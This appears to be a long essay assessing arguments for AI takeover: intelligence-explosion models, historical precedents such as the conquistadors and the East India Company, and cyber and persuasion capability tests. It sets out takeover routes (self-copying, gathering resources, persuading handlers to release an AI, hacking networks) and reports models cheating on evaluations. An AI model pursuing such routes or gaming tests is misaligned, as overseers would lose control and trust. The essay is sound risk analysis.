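A machine might get round some of these limits by becoming more intelligent. Bostrom argues that it could work on its own design, and that each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, dismisses this idea as a "rhetorical crutch", but Bostrom did offer a simple model, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, gives as

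rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power (*O*) is the effort people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance (*R*) is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by a given amount. The system's intelligence (*I*) grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Now suppose that the machine does all the work on itself and that its effort equals its intelligence, so *O* = *I*. Let *I* be 1 at the start and measure time in years. The result depends on what happens to recalcitrance as the machine improves:

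- If *R* stays at 1, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*. The machine improves in proportion to its intelligence, so growth is exponential: *I* = e<sup>*t*</sup>.
- If *R* = *I*, each improvement makes the next one harder. The two effects cancel, d*I*/d*t* = 1, and growth is linear: *I* = 1 + *t*.
- If *R* = 1/*I*, each improvement makes the next one easier, and d*I*/d*t* = *I*<sup>2</sup>. Dividing by *I*<sup>2</sup> and integrating gives 1 − 1/*I* = *t*, so *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after exactly one year.

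| Years | *I* if *R* = *I* | *I* if *R* = 1 | *I* if *R* = 1/*I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 5 | 6.00 | 148 | – |

After a tenth of a year, the three machines are within about 1% of each other, so someone who saw only the early progress could not tell which kind of growth it was. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a finite-time blow-up means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) mentions a well-known 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026. The model fitted the growth of its time, but population growth later slowed.

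Bostrom supports the 1/*I* case with an argument from history, which Thorstad quotes. If people have put constant effort into improving computers and the computers' capacity has doubled every 18 months, then recalcitrance must have fallen in proportion to 1/*I*, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows at a rate proportional to its size. Bostrom says that this doubling time roughly fits the combination of better software and Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

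Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also denies that transistor counts measure intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The rise in research effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If the effort per doubling rose only eighteen-fold, the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If transistors stand for intelligence, recalcitrance would still have fallen fast enough to produce a blow-up in Bostrom's model.

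Thorstad's doubt about transistors is much more damaging. If each doubling of transistors adds a fixed amount of intelligence, the same history shows linear gains that required eighteen times as much effort by the end, so recalcitrance rose eighteen-fold. The chip industry's record can therefore support an intelligence explosion or count against one, depending on the unit of intelligence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) points out that Bostrom never provides a unit.

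### Benthall on prediction

In Benthall's own model, optimisation power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, and growth settles to a constant rate. He thinks recalcitrance might well rise, because a system would find the easy improvements first. Lacking a unit of intelligence, he turns to one specific ability, prediction. He argues that improving one's intelligence in any field, including AI design, partly consists in making better predictions there. If prediction is very hard to improve, there will be no intelligence explosion.

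He imagines a machine that predicts by Bayes' rule:

P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) P(*H*) / P(*D*)

The probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D* equals its prior probability, multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and divided by the overall probability of the data. Such a machine could try to improve four things:

- Its accuracy in applying the rule, which cannot get better than perfect.
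- Its speed, which cannot exceed what its hardware allows.
- Its prior probabilities, which by definition contain whatever it has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them.
- Its data, which have no such ceiling but have to come from the outside world.

Benthall concludes that a machine could not cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own code. It would also need faster hardware and better data, which might become harder to get over time. He therefore thinks people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who can store and access data.

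The weakness in this argument is that a machine may start far below the ceiling. Applying Bayes' rule exactly takes far too much computation in all but simple cases, so real systems use approximations, and these could be very far from perfect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. This is some evidence that the approximations used in 2019 were very far from perfect, but nobody knows how much room for improvement in software is left.

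Benthall also assumes that the machine has to improve without outside help, whereas AI companies buy chips and collect data for their models. He describes his paper in its subtitle as a refutation of Bostrom, but he says that his argument is not decisive.

### Thorstad on explosive growth

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down.

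One of his arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He argues that machines would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

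He also expects bottlenecks. If a machine can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Physical limits may be among these bottlenecks. Transistors, for example, are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, he argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. His evidence is a study by Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In chess and Go, they measured performance by Elo rating, a score based on results against other players.

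The chess example is less helpful to Thorstad than he thinks. A player who is *D* Elo points ahead of an opponent can expect to score, as a share of the points available,

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

A player with a lead of 400 Elo points should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. With a lead of 800, the ratio is a hundred to one, and with 1,200 it is a thousand to one. A linear rise in Elo is thus an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and the odds are more relevant to someone who wants to know who will win. Weather is a better example for him, because in a chaotic system the forecast extends only linearly as errors shrink exponentially.

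Thorstad notes that without an intelligence explosion, it is harder to explain how one machine could dominate the world, because rivals would have more time to catch up and people would have more time to react. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that being first would give a superintelligence a decisive advantage. However, it doesn't show that machines will stop near the human level, because they could still become far more capable than people over a longer period, such as thirty years.

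### Estimating the feedback loop

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write and edit whole files. Some of Bostrom's variables can therefore be replaced with measurements, which Cunningham and colleagues try to do. Most of the team are economists, and the lead author works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do.

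They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given capability. Suppose efficiency rises by 1% while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If the pace of further improvements then rises by more than 1%, the growth rate rises by itself. If the pace rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls. Economists call the percentage by which the pace rises an elasticity. In the three versions of Bostrom's model above, it is 1 for constant recalcitrance, 0 for rising recalcitrance and 2 for falling recalcitrance.

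Even if machines did all AI research, progress could fizzle out if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. On this analysis, the statistician I. J. Good was wrong to be so sure when he wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch's index. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources for research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so one point takes a gain of about 15%. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive.

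Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point (1.09<sup>16</sup> ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

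They call this calibration very rough, and small changes to it can reverse the result. The 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. They also cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that estimate and keeping everything else the same lowers the threshold to about 7%.

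Other corrections would make the loop look weaker. If the engineers had become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point. Research resources may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. The loop is probably below the threshold, but not far enough below for anyone to be confident that it will stay there next year.

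Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI made one of them free but could not improve the other, the total cost would fall only by half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, to capture the common observation that the agents pick only the low-hanging fruit.

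METR has estimated something close to recalcitrance for one small task, in which programmers compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. Their 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. At that rate, the 33-fold speed-up, which equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, would have taken about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person. When METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, they made only small contributions.

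The power premise also depends on which abilities would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues think that a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, mainly affecting tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Messier skills would improve more slowly. Some obstacles are unrelated to intelligence, such as local opposition, which stopped at least twenty data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

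### Speed, copies and coordination

These limits would not protect people from a machine that only had to outperform them, because people can't predict chaotic systems far ahead or skip experiments either. The machine's advantage could come from ordinary sources, since a computer can run faster than a brain and anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained model.

Copies could also work together. *Superintelligence 5*, another part of the reading guide, compares organisations with individuals. A shop is no quicker than one person at stopping someone stealing chewing gum, but it can spend months planning where to put its guards. Numbers help more with preparation than with reaction. Speed helps with both, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could bring changes much faster than human institutions are designed to handle.

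Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that there are 100,000 copies of an AI, each as good as a competent human researcher and ten times as fast. That number of copies is reasonable by the field's standards, since Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of leading AI companies will reach the hundreds of thousands within a few years. A person works about 40 hours a week, but the copies can work all 168. Each copy therefore does as much thinking in a week as a person does in 10 × 168/40 = 42 weeks, and together they match 4.2 million full-time researchers.

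This total assumes that the work can be divided perfectly, which is rarely true. When it can't be, the human team needs even more people to make up for being slower, because each added person helps less. If a team's output grew only with the square root of its size, for example, a human team would need 42<sup>2</sup> times as many members as the AI team to keep up, or about 176 million people. On the other hand, copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so 100,000 of them may all overlook the same mistake.

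Experiments reduce the advantage more. If a weapons project takes a human team ten years, nine spent thinking and one waiting for tests, an AI team that thinks 42 times as fast would finish the thinking in about eleven weeks and the whole project in about 15 months. At MIRI's ten thousand times human speed, the thinking would take about eight hours, but the project would still take a year. If tests took five of the ten years, the AI team would need just over five years at either speed. Beyond a certain point, extra speed hardly helps, because the project's length depends mostly on how many tests it needs and how long they take.

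A lead of nearly nine years in weapons development would be a huge advantage, and the machine could be far from omniscient and still get it. So the power premise has an understandable mechanism. But the illustration also assumes that the human team has no AI of its own, that the machine can get its experiments done, and that whoever owns the computers lets 100,000 copies run on them for 15 months.

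### The chess argument

MIRI's claim that a person can be sure of losing to Stockfish without foreseeing the moves is reasonable, and the Elo formula shows why. Someone rated 800 points below an opponent should expect to score about 1%, a figure calculated from the ratings alone. The stronger player doesn't need to foresee the game either, because it can find a good reply to each new position as it arises, much as the driver keeps correcting her course. Chess is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that a machine could control events only by predicting them in detail.

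The Elo formula requires a rating gap measured in the same game, and nobody has measured such ratings for taking over the world. It also describes games in which both sides start with the same pieces. Understanding AI argues that because the sides are equal, even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive in chess. This is an exaggeration, since a 100-point lead gives an expected score of only 64%, but the equal start does matter, because a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

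Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with a handicap, give some idea of how much this might matter. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, small advantages such as an extra pawn, and still won the match 2½–1½. In 2020 it played six games without one of its knights against David Smerdon, a grandmaster weaker than Nakamura, and lost 5–1. By the usual point values, a knight is only a thirteenth of a player's forces apart from the king, but with it Komodo would almost certainly have won the match.

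However, training can help an engine overcome a handicap. Developers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, specifically to play without a knight, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games. So a material advantage can make up for a large gap in skill, but an advantage that is enough against one opponent may not be enough against a later one.

Some differences between chess and the real world would help an AI, and others would help its human opponents. Both chess players see the whole board and know all the rules, which lets an engine calculate many moves ahead. Generals don't know where all the enemy's forces are or what will happen when the fighting starts, so calculation is less useful to them. But this uncertainty also gives a clever opponent room to find actions that nobody else knew were possible. Chess players can't buy replacements for lost pieces, whereas an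 AI might gather resources, or persuade people to lend it theirs, before anyone realised there was a contest. If people noticed in time, they could switch off the AI's computers, while a chess player has to let the other side move.

People could also get help from another AI. Understanding AI points out that anyone can have about an even chance of beating a chess engine by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. Similarly, people facing the best AI would have the second-best AI to advise them, and the reviewer expects rival companies to be only months apart. That would be a strong defence unless one system got far ahead of the others, which is why the speed of self-improvement matters so much to the argument. The defence would also fail if the second-best AI deliberately gave bad advice, which would depend on its goals.

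## Precedents: what apes, conquistadors and corporations show

Nobody has seen a machine take control from people, so both sides argue from past cases in which greater ability did or did not bring control. Proponents usually cite the human rise over other apes or the European conquests of the sixteenth century. Critics tend to cite brilliant people who have no power and corporations that have not taken over the world.

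### Humans and other apes

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and summarises the ape argument. It holds that humans replaced chimpanzees and other animals because humans were more intelligent, so AI may eventually replace humans. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story as a parable in which each god sponsors a family of species. When the hominid-god announces that he has nearly won, the others object that his creatures have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god asks how an animal whose body cannot make rocket fuel could get into orbit.

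This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a mind can achieve only what its body seems equipped for. But reaching the Moon took far more than one person's intelligence. People with brains much like ours had spread to the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, yet humans got into space only in the last century. A difference in individual intelligence can't explain why astronauts had so much more power than Ice Age hunters.

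In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that the explanation is culture, because people learn from one another and pass on more than anyone could discover alone. One of their examples is Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition, the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, which became trapped in ice at King William Island. In *Culture*, Boyd adds that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they did not know how to hunt seals through the ice or sew caribou-skin clothes. Roald Amundsen learned these skills from the local people in 1903 and survived two winters there.

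Franklin's case is imperfect evidence, since the Inuit lived in small groups and even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed 129 men at once. The history of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland is better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears and bows. The survivors remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them, and went without for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced them.

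Herrmann and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half a battery of 16 tasks, described in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, but the children did much better on social ones. This suggests that humans begin life with an advantage in dealing with others. It doesn't show that adults reason no better than apes, because toddlers' reasoning is still developing.

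Boyd and colleagues are arguing partly against Pinker, who gives individual reasoning a larger role. He argues that people invent tools, traps and weapons by working out causes and effects, though he also holds, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), that intelligence, social life and language evolved together. Pinker is the best-known critic of the superintelligence argument, but his theory of human success fits that argument better than the main alternative, the cultural account, does. The question remains open. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review of explanations of human evolution, lists the cultural account as one hypothesis among several.

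Grace thinks the cultural account undermines the usual inference from apes to AI. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can buy drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. On this view, we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

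However, an AI could read much of what people have written, and many copies could work together. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, though some knowledge exists only in habits, customs and the layout of factories. If she is right, the danger remains under the cultural account, but it comes from a large population of machines with access to human knowledge rather than from a single brilliant machine.

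The ape case shows that one species can gain control over another's future by means the other can't understand. But chimpanzees didn't build humans, test them during development or own the land that fed them. They also had no chance to respond to a change that took thousands of generations.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

More than three centuries before Franklin, Hernán Cortés also led a few hundred well-equipped Europeans into a country they knew little about, but he captured the Aztec capital within about two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, used this conquest and two others in a post for AI Impacts to argue that a takeover does not require overwhelming power. The others were Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire and Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The table uses Kokotajlo's figures.

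| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | about 500 at first, about 1,000 in the final assault | 168 at first | usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | an empire of several million people | a larger empire | several rich states with ports |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors in the final assault | some Inca generals | allies from local conflicts |
| Epidemic | began during the war | already under way when he arrived | no part in his success |
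| Enemy firearms | none | none | sometimes more cannons than he had |

Cortés and Pizarro each gained peaceful access to an emperor, then took him hostage and ruled through him for a time. Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests that the invaders also relied on skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests.

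Historians give local people much more credit for the conquest than they get in the old story of a few hundred conquerors, and Kokotajlo's own numbers support this. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, only about one soldier in a hundred was Spanish. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons to join him. The evidence for Spanish cunning also comes largely from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that their letters and memoirs presented an exploitative conquest as a just war. The writers may have exaggerated their skill too.

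Kokotajlo probably understates the role of disease. In the comments on his post, he says disease had "fairly little" to do with Cortés's victory, because smallpox arrived late and also killed Cortés's allies. Cortés did seize the emperor before the epidemic, but the Aztecs then drove him out. By the time he returned to besiege the city, smallpox had killed many of its defenders, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

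He also understates the difference in weapons. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses or guns, and they found it extremely hard to stop a rider in armour. This matters to the comparison because Kokotajlo describes the advantage an AI would need as "better but not that much better".

Afonso matters to Kokotajlo's case because he won without an epidemic and against enemies with cannons. But he achieved less than Kokotajlo credits him with. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan to control the region's strategic ports by 1513. That year, however, Afonso attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it. Holding a chain of ports is also much easier than ruling an empire, especially for a country with excellent ships.

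Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, says that reading history books left his overall opinion unchanged. His central claim still holds after these corrections. A very small force gained control of millions of people by exploiting their divisions, and nobody involved was anything like omniscient. He infers that an AI might not need robots or new physical technology. People who took its advice could defeat people who did not, and the AI could be in charge by the end of the conflict.

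There is no reason, though, to think that the conquistadors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They won with better weapons, more experience of conquest, and luck. Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but says that "perhaps" intelligence would provide the same benefits. The power premise depends on that claim, and the conquests don't support it.

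An AI would also be in a weaker position than Cortés in one respect. The Aztecs could not attack Spain, but people could switch off the computers an AI ran on, unless it had already copied itself elsewhere. But the Spanish needed local people to work for them after the war, and an AI that could do without human labour would have less reason to keep people alive.

### Clever people without power

Grace points out that the cleverest people mostly don't run the world, though they might be expected to if intelligence readily substituted for other advantages. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force.

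Pinker makes a similar point about genius, in a passage that Hanania reproduces from the debate with Aaronson. In the early 1950s Albert Einstein proposed to save humanity by creating a world government. Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to one. Pinker says a machine that produced such proposals in seconds instead of years would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent. Einstein's example shows why speeding up a physicist would not be enough, but he is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence, which would also be better than people at politics.

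Defenders often reply that all humans have nearly the same intelligence, so differences between them reveal little about a much larger difference. Grace doubts that human intelligence varies so little, citing chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart and computers took about four decades to get from amateur level to beating the world champion in 1997. But chess ratings depend heavily on practice, and the worst players have barely studied the game, so the range of ratings is weak evidence that people differ as widely in general intelligence.

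Hanania's readers replied, more usefully, that killing people is easier than controlling them. A politician needs millions of people to cooperate to win an election, but a president can order a nuclear strike without predicting how each victim would have behaved. Hanania accepted this point and gave up his argument that society is too complex for an AI to control. The reply doesn't explain how the AI would obtain a weapon, since a president can launch missiles only because other people built them and gave him the authority.

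Like an AI, a clever person depends on what society allows. Grace notes that an AI may have no legal rights, property or wages, and that its owners will probably keep the money it earns. But a clever person has only one body and a few decades of working life, unlike an AI. Many clever people also don't want power, which partly explains why they lack it.

### Corporations

Corporations are a better comparison because they have neither a single body nor a fixed lifespan. Grace tests the risk argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, such as maximising revenue, that differ from human welfare. They seek money and influence, and their abilities far exceed any individual's. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that corporations should take control of the future, yet few people consider them a threat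 to human existence.

She anticipates the reply that corporations are not intelligent or coherent enough, or that the people in them keep them under control. She answers that the argument about AI must then include these conditions. This is a fair demand, and defenders can partly meet it. *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and says that corporations come closest to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone because many people can work on the parts at once. But a company can't copy its best engineer or make its employees think faster.

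An older reply is less convincing. According to *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, Muehlhauser did not count organisations as potential superintelligences because they are less versatile than humans. But a large company can hire people with almost any skill, so it is hard to see what one person can do that the company can't.

It seems more important that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse orders, leak plans or resign, and a company that killed everyone would have no staff or customers. This protection would weaken if companies replaced their employees with AI, because the AI might not object to the same things.

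Having human employees has not always stopped a corporation from seizing power. In 1757, at the Battle of Plassey, about 3,000 troops of the English East India Company defeated an army of roughly 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal, after one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, secretly agreed to change sides. Within a decade the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it went on to rule much of India. The British government, which was more powerful than the company, gradually brought it under control and took over its territories in 1858. If an AI became more powerful than any government, there would be no stronger human institution to stop it.

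### Why the cases give no probability

Estimating the chance of an AI takeover from such cases would require counting the failures too, because three successes would be a success rate of 50% in six attempts but only 5% in sixty. Kokotajlo denies picking only favourable examples and says the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts for each success. But he found Afonso by looking for a third success, and that kind of search doesn't turn up failures. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition of roughly 110 men on the coast of Yucatán. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had earlier defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four are known to have survived.

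Even with a complete list of expeditions, we could not estimate how likely an AI takeover is, because it is unclear what an AI should be compared with. Conquistadors succeeded fairly often, but only a handful of the millions of corporations that have existed ever ruled a country, and humans are the only one of several million animal species to have come to dominate the rest. These comparisons give very different rates, and we have no historical basis for choosing between them. Kokotajlo claims only that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large part of the world. That is enough to refute the claim that a takeover would require magic, but not to estimate its likelihood.

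## Capability tests: which routes to power have been measured

Capability tests measure AI systems directly, so they avoid the problem of deciding which historical case an AI resembles. Researchers have tested several abilities that risk arguments rely on, including hacking, persuasion, helping with biology and working unsupervised for long periods. These tests all involve present-day systems, so a success shows that an ability doesn't require superintelligence, while a failure is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

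### Cyber operations

An AI that could break into computers might steal money, copy itself to machines its owners don't control, or spy on people who plan to switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, the attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take people 20 hours.

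Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

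With only ten attempts each, the newer version would be at least this far ahead about 13% of the time even if both versions had the same 45% chance of success. But it also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, so the improvement was probably real.

Nobody was defending either network, and the tests did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

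AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The simulated network had much stronger security, including automated protection software, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

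Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Most importantly, no security team was watching for intruders, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. These statements are compatible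 because many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

A high score also does not always mean that a model has the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In the Zero Energy runs, however, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to check them and build their own tools, which looks like real problem-solving.

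### Defenders who respond

A simulated network without a security team stays the same throughout an attack. On a real network, people may notice the intruder, disconnect machines and change passwords. Noticing one step in time may be enough to stop the attack, so they don't have to make every step difficult.

If an attack has 32 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of alerting the defenders, the chance of completing all 32 unnoticed is 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19%. With a 1% chance of an alert per step, the chance of success is about 72%. An attacker who is good at every step can therefore still fail because small risks of detection add up, and the tests did not penalise detection.

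GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that read its alerts the next morning might be too late. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen on a defended network, where only Claude Mythos reached the end. Booz Allen used security logs and intrusion-detection sensors to score the models, but these protect a network only if someone or something responds to them quickly.

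Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts would have a 97% chance of breaking into an unchanging network at least once in ten tries. If the defenders fixed the weakness after the first failure, the model's overall chance might stay close to 30%. Such fixes protect a particular organisation better than organisations in general, because an attacker with many copies of the model could try a thousand companies at once and break into about 300 on the first attempt. But an AI that wanted to prevent people from switching it off might need particular targets, and these could be among the best defended.

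Defenders also use AI. The UK government has cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and its staff used advanced models to find over 400 software flaws, which they then fixed. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes trying the same approach on its own research platform. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article on cyber defence, cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

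During tests, AI agents have already broken into the live networks of some real organisations. But an agent that controlled a company's network would not necessarily control the company, because staff could still unplug the machines. Anyone arguing that AI could take over has to explain why staff would not do this, or why it would not matter if they did.

### Persuasion

One possible reason is that the AI talks them out of it. Bostrom suggested that a confined superintelligence might persuade its handlers to release it, and we now have better evidence about machine persuasion than he had. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations.

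In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They measured each persuader's effect relative to a conversation unrelated to politics.

The toughest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average.

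AI seems to have been more persuasive because it was faster. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So the best evidence of superhuman persuasion can be explained without assuming that AI has a mysterious understanding of human psychology. Insisting on short messages and taking time over them may be a partial defence.

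AI was also better at raising money. In an experiment where participants could donate a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither group had a detectable effect on new donations.

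Persuading a handler to release an AI would be much harder than getting someone to give away part of a £1 bonus. The handler would know they were talking to an AI, might expect manipulation and could ask a colleague for advice. But the AI might need to succeed only once. If each conversation had a one in a thousand chance of working, 500 independent conversations would give it about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring two people to approve any release would help a great deal, since the AI would have to persuade both. Hackenburg and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that AI can out-argue experts, but not the claim that it can get careful people to break a rule.

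### Biology

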